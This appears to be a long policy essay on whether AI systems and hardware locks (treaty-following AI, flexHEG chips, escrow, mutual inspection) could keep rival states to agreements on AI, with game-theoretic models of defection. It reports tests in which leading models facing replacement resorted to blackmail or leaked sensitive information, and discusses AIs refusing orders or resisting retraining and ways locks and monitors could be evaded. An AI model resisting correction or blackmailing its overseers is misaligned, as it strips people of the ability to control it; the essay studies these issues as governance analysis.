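Optimists can reply that checkers will improve too. An AI could test its successor in thousands of simulated crises, run many copies of itself to look for faults, and study the successor's internal workings as well as its answers. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states might settle for testing an agent until they all found its decisions acceptable, even if they never understood its reasoning. They could later confirm that the deployed model's weights matched those of the approved version, which would reveal any tampering after approval but not a fault that was already present.

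Rival states could also help build the successor. Their own AI systems might help train and inspect it, and the states might hold its weights jointly so that none of them could alter it alone. A rival would have to trust the AI enforcing the agreement, and would probably find that easier if it had helped build that AI. Even then, one side might sabotage the training without the other side's inspectors noticing. But the states wouldn't need certainty, because an agreement with some risk of failure may still be better than a war.

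Two generations of AI might also read the same treaty differently. A government will want its agents to choose readings that favour it, as its lawyers do now, and small departures could accumulate as each generation builds on the last one's decisions. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a tribunal of human judges, which could slow this drift by ruling on disputes and hypothetical cases.

Governments could also try to influence the agents by corrupting what they read. Researchers found in 2025 that the Pravda network, a set of websites and social media accounts, was producing as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives at least a third of the time. Treaty-following agents would be less exposed to this if they relied only on authenticated records of how states had applied the treaty.

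### What the state can do without the AI's consent

A government that holds an AI's weights could cheaply retrain it to drop the restriction, even if the AI refused to help. The inductive rule covers the step from system n to system n + 1, but not the step from system n to an unrestricted version of system n, which would be just as capable.

To prevent this, the states would have to control access to the weights. They could hold the weights jointly, or use chips that run only models approved by several governments, as a flexHEG might. These measures could work, but they would make the AI's commitment depend on the hardware. If better AI helped a state break into the chips, the restriction inside the model would not last long. The restricted AI would refuse to help, though, so the state would have to rely on human engineers and any unrestricted systems it still had.

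The government could also build a separate AI that never had the restriction. If the treaty covered only some departments, another department could do the forbidden work, and so could a private company if the treaty covered only the state. *Treaty-Following AI* considers extending the rules to all AI agents in a country's territory and requiring governments to use treaty-following agents to police private ones. It also argues that many states would struggle to hide a large data centre, because other states could look for the site and its electricity use or learn of it from spies.

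The size of a secret project matters because it would have to compete with the restricted AI that the state was using openly. If the restricted AI made most new discoveries and its research moved quickly, a small secret team might fall so far behind that it posed little threat. But the team could start with stolen or copied weights, and it might need only one dangerous capability. The state would also keep any inventions the restricted AI had already produced.

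### Refusing orders and accepting correction

An AI that refuses to obey its own government conflicts with a common principle of AI safety, that people should be able to correct an AI or shut it down. Developers can't be sure that training gave a system the goals they intended, so they want to be able to fix mistakes. *Treaty-Following AI* describes tests in which leading models that faced replacement or a change in their company's goals sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, even when told not to. An AI that resisted retraining in order to protect a treaty might look just like one that resisted because its training had gone wrong.

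Shutdown is the easier part of this conflict to resolve. A treaty-following agent could refuse forbidden tasks and still let its government turn it off, and *Treaty-Following AI* expects states to retain the ability to stop their agents at a moment's notice. A rival should have little objection to this, since a leader that turns off its AI becomes weaker.

Correction is harder, because a government that is free to retrain its AI to repair a fault could also retrain it to remove the restriction. The states could let any government shut down its own AI but require several governments to approve changes to it. However, a government that discovered a dangerous fault would then have to leave its AI switched off until its rivals agreed to a repair, and they might demand something in return or delay because the shutdown benefited them.

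### Rules that last too long

In the most ambitious version of this position, the great powers would jointly build an AI, give it control of enough weapons to enforce their agreement, and let it maintain the rules indefinitely. This could create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. One example he gives in *What is a Singleton?* is a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Such an enforcer would remove the commitment problem between the states, because none of them could break the agreement and get away with it.

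Binding successors would also preserve any mistakes in the agreement. The terms would reflect how much power each state had when it signed, and a state with a temporary advantage could make that advantage permanent. The leaders who negotiated the deal might protect their own hold on power by having the enforcer defend them against their own citizens as well as each other.

Treaty-following AI need not make commitments permanent. *Treaty-Following AI* expresses hope for "nearly irrevocable" commitments in some areas, such as promises to share the benefits of AI, but it also discusses withdrawal clauses and a tribunal that could change its rulings as circumstances changed. Either provision would make both good and bad rules easier to escape. If the leader could withdraw with a year's notice, its AI agents would follow the treaty for that year and then help it do whatever the treaty had forbidden.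 Requiring every party's consent would prevent the leader from leaving unilaterally, but any state that benefited from a bad rule could then keep it in force.

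## The case that a lock need only last long enough and fail visibly

Supporters of temporary locks accept that a determined state can eventually break any lock. They argue that a lock is still useful if it lasts long enough, and its failure is visible enough, for other states to respond in time. If the leader needed a year to turn a broken lock into a decisive advantage, and its rival could notice and respond within six months, the rival would have much less reason to attack in advance.

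Patell and Guest add that the rival may need reassurance only until it catches up in AI or gains some other strategic strength. A lock that fails in year three would then be good enough if the rival caught up in year two. Nobody knows how long catching up would take. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months, but China could need far longer to catch up if American AI were speeding up American research.

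### Breakout time

The closest precedent is the nuclear agreement Iran reached with six world powers in 2015. It left Iran able to enrich uranium but was meant to lengthen its breakout time. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* defines this as the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb (about 27 kilograms).

American negotiators had instructions to raise Iran's breakout time to a year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The deal limited Iran's enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, its enrichment level to 3.67 percent, and its centrifuges to 5,060 of the oldest and least capable type. Iran had previously held 12,000 kilograms, some enriched to almost 20 percent, and 19,000 centrifuges. The Arms Control Association (2021) estimates that the limits raised the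 breakout time from two or three months to about twelve.

The negotiators expected a year to be long enough for inspectors to detect a violation and for other countries to stop it. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* disputes this. The year would have to cover finding the evidence, persuading other governments that it was sound, agreeing on a response and carrying it out.

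Breakout time also covers only part of the time needed to make a usable weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out that a country with enough uranium for one bomb would still have to build it, and would then be relying on a single untested device. Making several bombs would take longer and give others more chances to notice.

A breakout time for AI would be just as hard to define. The leader might open its chips in a week, train a forbidden system in three months and need another year to turn that system into a military advantage. The time that matters to the rival runs from the first visible sign of a break to the last moment when a response would still work.

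### Reversal as a matter of time and cost

Researchers on nuclear disarmament have long faced a similar problem, because a country that gives up its bombs still knows how to make them. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that states can reverse any act of disarmament, so the useful question is how costly and difficult reversal would be. A state that takes its warheads apart but keeps the components can rearm easily. If it also gives up its weapons-usable material and the plants that produce it, rearming would be slow, expensive and hard to hide. Other states could then estimate how much warning they would get. Cliff and colleagues consider this arguably the most important benefit.

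One case Cliff and colleagues discuss is North Korea, where work to disable the Yongbyon nuclear site aimed to delay a restart by about a year. They call this "hardly an irreversible setback", though American negotiators also wanted a one-year margin from Iran. A year's delay does little to make disarmament permanent, but it may give other states enough time to act.

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) distinguishes "total" irreversibility, which no process can guarantee, from "adequate" irreversibility. Ritchie also explains that a dormant weapons programme can become harder to restart because much of the skill involved comes from practice and is lost as people retire or change careers. American weapons laboratories began to lose expertise in this way in the 1990s, until the government intervened.

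A lock on AI would probably weaken with age instead. The leader would keep using AI for permitted work, so its chips, algorithms and engineers would improve while the lock stayed the same. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* similarly objects that building nuclear weapons from scratch would be "vastly easier" the second time because everyone now knows it can be done. A state that deleted a forbidden AI model could also expect to train its replacement more cheaply. An estimate of how long the leader would need to escape could therefore soon be outdated.

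### How much risk a rival would accept

An illustrative example shows how the length of a lock's term affects the rival's choice. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the leader defeated the lock and exploited its freedom, and 30 by going to war now. It will wait if the chance of defeat is no more than 30 percent. If r₁ is the chance that the lock fails in the first year, r₂ the chance that it fails in the second year after surviving the first, and so on, the chance that it fails within n years is

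1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

The table compares a lock whose yearly risk stays at 5 percent with one whose risk starts at 5 percent and doubles every year.

| Length of term | Chance of defeat, constant yearly risk | Chance of defeat, doubling yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 years | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| 3 years | 14.3% | 31.6% |
| 4 years | 18.5% | 59.0% |
| 5 years | 22.6% | 91.8% |

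If the risk stays constant, the rival would accept a five-year term, which carries a 23 percent chance of defeat. If the risk doubles each year, it would accept a two-year term at 14.5 percent but refuse a three-year term at 32 percent.

The two states could agree on two years at a time, but renewing the same lock would not work. In the second term, the yearly risk would be 20 percent and then 40 percent, or 52 percent combined. They would have to replace or strengthen the lock at each renewal. Even if every replacement brought the yearly risk back down to 5 percent, the combined risk would be 27 percent over two terms and 37 percent over three. A rival that looked this far ahead would wait only if it expected the danger to pass within about four years.

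These figures assume that the leader always gets to exploit a defeated lock. Suppose instead that the rival has a 75 percent chance of noticing in time, and that it would lose 30 by responding, the same as in a war now. If the lock were defeated, the rival would then lose 47.5 on average (75 percent of 30 plus 25 percent of 100). It could tolerate a 63 percent chance of defeat, so it would accept a four-year term even with a doubling risk. But the leader's growth might increase the loss from responding. If that loss were 60, the rival could tolerate only a 43 percent chance of defeat and would accept three years at most.

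### How the time to respond shrinks

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this problem for two countries that agree to pause the development of more capable AI. Either could secretly resume. The other can answer in time only if

D + ℓ < T

where D is the time it takes to detect the violation, ℓ is the time it takes to respond, and T is the time the violator needs to gain a decisive lead.

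T, the time a cheating country would need to overtake the leader, falls during the pause even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips that would speed up the forbidden research if one of them later broke the agreement. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind a leader that had stopped would need 12 months to overtake it if the cheating began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year in, and 5.7 months if it began two years in. Detecting every violation within a year would therefore be soon enough at the start of the pause, but not later. If the cheating began a year in and the leader discovered it after ten months, the leader would already have lost its lead.

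Gan also considers violations by the leader, which matter more for a lock on the leader's AI. One version assumes that a violation becomes decisive once the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 12 months of full-speed work from the start of the pause. Research capacity doubles every year. For a violation that begins d months into the pause, the time needed in months is then

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))

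This gives 12 months at the start, 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two.

A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which eventually costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. With Gan's invented payoffs, this happens when the window falls below 6.9 months, and the leader's window reaches that point after 12.4 months. If the leader's window stays fixed at 12 months, the agreement can last 18.9 months, but needing two months to respond to a violation cuts this to 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. Because the payoffs are only illustrative, these figures don't predict how long a real agreement would last.

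Gan's standard of deterrence would also leave a frightened rival exposed. In the main example, a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in time is enough to make cheating no more attractive than complying. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A rival that feared for its survival would want much closer monitoring.

Catching up might not solve the rival's problem either. In Gan's model, a follower that matches the leader's computing power but is still six months behind could overtake a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Closely matched countries have less time to respond to each other's violations, so an agreement between them needs more monitoring.

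Limiting the number of chips as well as their use would keep the window open longer. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay about a proposed pause in AI development, compares the chips that build up during a pause to "dry tinder" that could make later progress faster and more dangerous. In Gan's model, T would stay constant if research capacity stopped growing, though in practice better algorithms could still shorten it.

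### Fixed terms and renewal

An agreement could run for a fixed period and end with a conference where its members vote on whether to extend it. Finke points out that everyone can verify when such a term has expired, but that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its final months preparing to race. A leader could similarly stockpile chips and plan the forbidden work until its lock expired, without violating anything.

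Critics of the Iran deal had a similar worry, and the Carnegie Endowment (2015) warned that Iran would advance its capabilities while the restrictions were in force and still have them when the restrictions ended. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, a country effectively has a nuclear weapons capability once it can produce bomb material faster than inspectors can detect it. A vote on renewing an AI lock would therefore have to take place while the rival still had time to respond to a refusal.

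Withdrawal clauses raise the same issue. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. The notice period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that has suddenly acquired enough chips to compete with them. But it would also let the leader free itself with four months' warning, which might be too little for its rival. *The Irreversibility Paradox (2023)* describes this conflict in nuclear arms control, where negotiators want agreements that last but also need room to respond to new circumstances.

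### Assets held in escrow

Escrow could keep a penalty available after the leader has become too strong for ordinary sanctions. The first difficulty Patell and Guest raise is when to return the assets. If the leader gets them back on a fixed date, it can attack the next day. Escrowing AI chips that the leader uses remotely would avoid this, because the host would never have to return them. Alternatively, the host could return the assets a set time after the leader reached an agreed level of AI capability. The rival would then be safer for a limited period while it negotiated or caught up, which is all that supporters of temporary locks ask for.

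The stake would also have to stay valuable as the leader grew richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the American economy grows, or choosing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. The threat of losing artefacts seems unlikely to deter a government from pursuing world domination, so a growing stock of chips looks more promising.

A dominant leader might take its assets back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival. The leader would then have to strike the rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. Spreading the chips among several hosts would make it harder still.

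This reply works only if the host can act within minutes and is willing to anger a state that may be about to dominate the world. The leader might also disable the demolition system through the same network connection it uses to run the chips. Or it might no longer need the chips, because it could already have used them to train a powerful system and copied the weights home. If the host then destroyed the chips, the leader would lose future computing power but keep the system.

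### Automatic degradation

Automatic degradation would not need a willing host. Patell and Guest describe, for example, a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike. They find a partial precedent in the "snapback" clause that accompanied the Iran deal. Any party to the deal could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The violator therefore could not escape sanctions just because other countries failed to agree.

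The Council could also vote to stop the process, and Patell and Guest are unsure whether an AI version should allow such an override. A dominant leader might force others to use it, but without it a false alarm could destroy vital assets. The states could choose to lock the assets for a few months instead of destroying them, which would make mistakes less harmful but also weaken the deterrent.

The leader would want to hide its attack from the trigger, while the rival might fake an attack to set it off and cripple the leader. Patell and Guest think that jamming a message may be easier than forging one with a valid cryptographic signature, which would favour the leader. But if the trigger relied on radar or seismic sensors, creating a false alarm might be easier than hiding every trace of a real attack.

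One way to counter jamming is to use chips that, like the flexHEG, stop working unless others keep renewing their permission to run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* discusses this option as "operating licences". A leader that blocked communications would also block its own renewals. This assumes the leader could not break into the chips and remove the licence requirement. The licences would also have to be short. With three-month licences, the leader could have almost three months of full use after the others stopped renewing them, and in Gan's example, a leader two years into the pause would need only 3.9 months to gain a decisive lead.

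### Whether the leader could hide the break

None of these responses helps if nobody notices the violation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear monitoring systems. Their weaker predecessors repeatedly missed secret facilities, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Undiscovered violations would not appear in this record. It still suggests that states can improve monitoring after a failure, although with AI the first failure might be decisive.

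Secret AI work may also be harder to find than a secret enrichment plant. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state could spread a large training run over many small data centres, and that better algorithms would reduce the number of chips it needed. Most of the monitoring methods they review would take years to develop.

AI could help the monitors as well as the violator. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation (2025)* models a contest between AI that helps states build nuclear weapons and AI that helps others detect them. In the model, states make more secret attempts once they judge the risk of detection low enough. The model assumes at least a 10 percent chance of detection, but a chance that low would hardly reassure anyone. If the rival in the earlier example had only a 10 percent chance of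 noticing in time, it could tolerate a 32 percent chance of defeat, barely more than the 30 percent it would tolerate if it could never respond.

Monitors could look for preparations to break a lock as well as for the break itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests random inspections for tampering, and logs that would show when someone had switched a chip off. Intelligence agencies could watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changed. The leader would have to hide all these signs throughout its preparations.

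### Whether the rival could and would respond

A rival that notices in time that the lock has failed still needs a response it can carry out within months. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI (2025)* points out that states modify their strategic weapons very slowly. For example, the United States began building its first Columbia-class nuclear missile submarine in 2020 and planned to finish it in 2031. If AI greatly sped up the search for ways to defeat such weapons, a state could not keep up by building new ones after each discovery. The rival would therefore need to have its response ready before the lock failed.

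Cliff and colleagues describe Jonathan Schell's argument that states that give up nuclear weapons should keep the ability to rebuild them quickly. A state tempted to rearm would then have little to gain, because it would know that others could soon follow. An AI leader's rival could similarly keep chips and trained staff in reserve, ready to resume its own forbidden work if the leader broke the lock.

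The objections to Schell's idea apply here too. Cliff and colleagues cite a National Academy of Sciences report that warned that a permitted reserve would make cheating easier to do and harder to detect, and that states might rush to rearm in a crisis. The reserve would also have to survive an attack, but inspections would probably reveal its location. Large data centres would be especially exposed because they are hard to hide or move.

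Finally, the rival has to prefer responding to giving in. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a violation responds by resuming its own AI development. It will do so only if the influence it expects to recover is worth the extra cost and the extra risk of an AI catastrophe. In one scenario, an unrestricted race beginning at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that point the leader would rather let a cheating follower go ahead than join the race, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. But the time to respond keeps shrinking, and by month 10.4 the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries will pay.

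## The case that mutual inspection is safer than a hard lock

A state that discovers a rival's violation in time may still be unable to respond if its own chips block the forbidden work. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Part III of the flexHEG series), Aarne and Petrie (2025) conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if states monitored each other's AI work than if their chips blocked it.

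In a verification-based agreement, chips only report how they are used, so a member can break the agreed norms at any time, but the others will then stop complying too. A ruleset-based agreement uses chips that block forbidden work. No member can abandon those rules quickly, so a member that has complied may still be bound by them after another has found a way around them.

### When only one side is free

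Suppose two states adopt a ruleset-based agreement, and one secretly finds a software flaw that removes the restrictions from thousands of chips at once. It can start the forbidden work while the other state's chips still block it. Even after the honest state finds out, it has to develop its own way of unlocking its chips, which could take months. Under a verification-based agreement, the honest state could have started racing the day it found out.

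The damage depends on how the lock fails. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state that had to open chips by hand would gain its advantage gradually, because the work would be slow. A software flaw could unlock a very large number of chips almost at once. They think even the possibility of such a flaw could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to important states.

### Vetoes and withheld signatures

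In the basic design, a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, must all sign each of the regular updates that the chips need to keep running. This protects the approvers from abusive rules, but it also helps a state that has secretly broken the lock. That state can keep its rivals restricted by refusing to sign looser rules. It can also refuse to sign any update at all, so that its rivals' chips stop working when the current update expires while its own altered chips keep running.

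One remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current update without the others. But an approver could then publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also makes blackmail easier. If two of three approvers must sign, for instance, any two can threaten to shut down the third's chips by refusing to sign.

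Chips could also prove which update they are running and block a return to an earlier one. A cheating state might then claim to have lost some chips in transit and move them to a secret data centre. Another option is to keep each approver's signing key inside a secure processor that numbers every update, so the approver cannot sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that system to future research.

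Finally, a chip whose update had expired could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules instead of shutting down. It might still run small computations and AI models that the members had already approved. This fallback would be very hard to build into early versions, and major states would probably not accept being limited to basic rules for long.

These remedies all help keep the honest state's chips running, but none lets it do the forbidden work. It needs new rules for that, and the cheating state can veto them. Majority voting would remove the veto in a large group, but with only two blocs, removing the veto would let each release itself from the lock.

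### When a state gains by breaking the agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when two states would keep an agreement. They set the value of keeping it at 1 for each state. If one state breaks it, the other soon does the same and they race to build the most powerful AI. The loser gets zero, and if the race ends in catastrophe, both get zero. The model has three other terms:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race.
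- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or AI systems escaping human control.
- P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins, if there is no catastrophe, when it is the first to defect (break the agreement).

A defector avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − P(doom). It then has a P(W|D) chance of receiving U(W). Multiplying these terms gives the expected value of defecting, so the agreement is stable if

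U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. Multiplying 1.5 by the 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so a state keeps the agreement as long as its chance of winning by defecting first is below 1/1.35, or 0.74. A verification-based agreement should keep that chance near 0.5, because the other side can respond quickly. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56, and even a small head start makes defection worthwhile.

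The result therefore depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. Aarne and Petrie suggest that U(W) would be close to 1 for a state that cared little about further gains, and between 2 and 10 for one that valued each additional piece of territory or wealth as much as the last. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. But a rival most fears a leader with a high U(W), and the agreement is least stable with that leader.

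They also state that if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), the agreement is stable whatever the value of P(W|D). This does not follow from their inequality. The hardest case is a defector that is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe, so that P(W|D) is 1. Stability then requires

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

The two cutoffs agree only when U(W) is 2. When it is 1.5, the risk only has to be above 33 percent, but their version gives 67 percent. When it is 3, the risk has to be above 67 percent, but their version gives 33 percent. For example, with U(W) at 3 and a 40 percent risk, a state would gain by defecting if its chance of winning was above 56 percent.

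The model can also estimate how much an honest state would lose if only the other side cheated. With U(W) at 1.5 and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, an even race with no agreement is worth 0.675 to each side. Suppose a state that secretly broke a hard lock would have a 90 percent chance of winning, while one that cheated on a verification-based agreement would have only a 60 percent chance. The honest state would expect 0.135 in the first case and 0.54 in the second. It would therefore prefer the hard lock to an open race only if it put the chance of cheating below 38 percent, but it could accept the verification-based agreement at up to 71 percent. However, a verification-based agreement is also easier to cheat on, so the higher tolerance may be necessary.

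### What the leader's growth does to P(W|D)

P(W|D) depends on whether the rival discovers the violation in time and on how well the leader would do in an open race. If q is the chance of timely discovery, r is the leader's chance of winning an open race, and an undiscovered violation always succeeds, then

P(W|D) = 1 − q(1 − r)

The leader's growth can make both q and r worse for the rival. In Gan's model, inspections find a violation at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). As computing power accumulates, w shrinks, and inspections at the same rate catch fewer violations in time.

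The table uses the shrinking window that Gan calculates for violations by the leader. It assumes that inspections initially have a 90 percent chance of discovering a violation in time. In the last column, the leader's chance of winning an open race starts at 50 percent and rises by 10 percentage points a year.

| Time since signing | Window for response | Chance of timely discovery | P(W\|D), open race stays even | P(W\|D), leader's odds improve |
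|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.0 months | 90% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 year | 7.0 months | 74% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 2 years | 3.9 months | 52% | 0.74 | 0.84 |

When U(W) is 1.5, the limit is 0.74. The agreement reaches that limit after two years if an open race would stay even, or during the second year if the leader's odds improve. When U(W) is 2, the agreement becomes unstable in the second month.

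Better inspections could slow this down. They would have to find violations about three times as fast as at the start to keep the chance of timely discovery at 90 percent for two years. But once the leader's chance of winning an open race passes 74 percent, even instant discovery is not enough, because the leader would gain by publicly renouncing the agreement.

Growth could make the prize for winning larger as well. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a state far enough ahead could give up part of its lead to develop AI more carefully, which would reduce P(doom). A high risk of catastrophe might therefore restrain the leader at first but not once it was far ahead.

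### Differences between the leader and its rival

The model gives both states the same values, so a single inequality covers them. If the states were unequal, each would have its own inequality, and the agreement would fail if either had enough to gain by leaving. The model also allows a state only to cooperate or race, which leaves out preventive war. It fixes the value of cooperation at 1, although a rival might expect less each year if permitted uses of AI made the leader richer and stronger.

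Unequal chances of winning affect whether the leader joins at all. Aarne and Petrie argue that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might plausibly join. But with the values in their main example, racing would be worth 1.08 to that leader, more than the agreement, so it would refuse. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if the rival's concessions made the agreement worth more than 1.08. If the leader's chance of winning later rose to 95 percent, it would want terms worth more than 1.28.

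*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) concludes instead that a leader that would probably win anyway has little reason to risk racing, since a state that wins by racing in the model has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a winner-takes-all contest, with moderate uncertainty about the technology. The paper's equations imply that the leader would join a mutual pause even if it thought catastrophe no worse than defeat. Its rival would join only if catastrophe was at least 1.8 times as bad as a safe victory was good.

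The two models differ because they assume different kinds of agreement. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause makes development safer but leaves the leader with the same 80 percent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie's agreement preserves the balance of power, so the leader gives up its expected victory. A leader may readily accept a pause if it still expects to win afterward, but such a pause would do little to reassure a rival that fears domination.

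The leader's growth could make the follower the more likely defector, because the follower would gain less from cooperating and have more reason to advance secretly. When Gan raises the leader's expected share of control from 50 to 60 percent, the last month in which the agreement can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9.

### How bad defeat would be

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model scores defeat by a rival as badly as nuclear war or the loss of control to AI. A state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. Scoring defeat as less bad makes defection more attractive, so the limit on P(W|D) in their main example falls from 0.74 to 0.68 if defeat is worth 0.3 instead of zero, and to 0.61 if it is worth 0.5. If defeat stays at zero and catastrophe is worth −1, the limit rises to 0.81.

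Aarne and Petrie's 10 percent figure for catastrophe is also a rough judgement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie include lesser disasters and assume that the danger would be greater without international coordination. They also simplify by assuming that a state either wins or loses outright, and that any detected violation ends the agreement. In practice, a state caught in a small violation might restore some trust by accepting more intrusive inspections.

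A shared danger restrains states only if each believes that its own restraint will reduce that danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding such dangers to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which waiting does nothing to prevent catastrophe, because the other side goes ahead regardless. In that case, making the catastrophe worse does not change a state's decision to race. Inspection helps by giving each state evidence that the other has stopped.

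### Inspection without new chips

States might not need special hardware to begin mutual inspection. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China put human inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to the sites and could read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use. Many companies already collect this information for themselves.

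The obvious drawback of mutual inspection is that it would expose the companies' secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets already leak through departing staff, published research and spying, so inspectors would expose little more. A leader confident that it could protect its secrets would probably disagree. Choussat and Khoja also expect that if one country expelled the inspectors, the other would slow it down with export controls, sabotage or cyberattacks. Those threats may deter the leader less as its power grows.

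AI inspectors would also lack physical tests like those arms inspectors use. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors told missile types apart by measuring their neutron emissions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Computations leave no physical traces, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out, so inspectors would depend on records that the other side might falsify.

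*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that owners must switch off any group of chips if inspectors can't be confident about what it is doing, and that inspectors check that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect such measures to work at declared sites, though not against hidden chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that data-centre monitoring, a less disruptive check, could be ready within a few years, given serious effort.

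Inspectors can report a violation but can't stop it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the states concerned and cannot enforce its findings alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that an equivalent agency for AI would face the same limits. The safety of a verification-based agreement therefore depends on the other states remaining strong enough to respond.

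### What a hard lock does better

The freedom to respond at once also makes a verification-based agreement more dangerous when it fails. Both sides would have large stocks of unrestricted chips, which they could immediately use for the work they had agreed to avoid. Under a ruleset-based agreement that nobody had broken, the chips would still block that work. A state that wanted to leave would first have to make new chips, which would give other states time to react. Aarne and Petrie note that no country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that states could deliberately keep it that way.

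In the model, the danger of a sudden race can discourage defection. If such a race raised P(doom) from 10 to 30 percent, with U(W) at 1.5, a state would need a 95 percent chance of winning for defection to be worthwhile. But this deterrent would not help if the agreement collapsed by accident, for instance after a false accusation of cheating, and the resulting race would be more dangerous.

A hard lock would also be better if a brief violation could let the leader win before its rival responded. Aarne and Petrie thought in 2025 that this was not particularly plausible, because with nearly instant verification the leader might have only a few hours. But human inspectors would take longer to find a violation, and governments would take longer still to agree on a response, so the leader might have weeks or months.

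States could combine the two approaches. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could block the most dangerous kinds of training, while states share safety-test results for other powerful models. If one side secretly broke this narrower lock, its rival could still respond with anything except the blocked training.

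## Whether better AI helps lock-breakers more than lock-makers

A hard lock is most dangerous when one state can secretly break it while its rivals stay bound, so the danger depends a lot on how difficult the lock is to break. To break the flexHEG, the leader might have to defeat only one of its three kinds of protection. An enclosure keeps people away from the chip, cryptography prevents anyone from forging the other states' signatures, and software applies the rules.

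States can probably already open the best enclosures without AI. In cryptography and software, AI became much better at finding flaws during 2026, but lock-makers can use the same AI to find and fix them before they install a lock. After installation, lock-makers are at a disadvantage because the leader's AI keeps improving while the lock changes slowly or not at all.

### Physical enclosures

Public research suggests that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, judge that a state could probably do it. They found the cost per additional device hard to estimate. When they wrote, only four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard for equipment that handles cryptographic keys. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, some of which IBM sells, but researchers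 had broken an older IBM device.

The manufacturers reveal little about how these devices resist tampering. This secrecy would not suit a lock used between rivals, because each side would want to inspect the design for hidden flaws. The enclosure would therefore have to withstand engineers who knew exactly how it worked.

An AI chip is also harder to seal than a small security device. A leading chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure. Hardware also breaks down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware faults. Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody can reopen, perhaps with spare chips inside to replace failed ones. If owners could open the enclosures for repairs, the leader would have a regular excuse to open its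 own.

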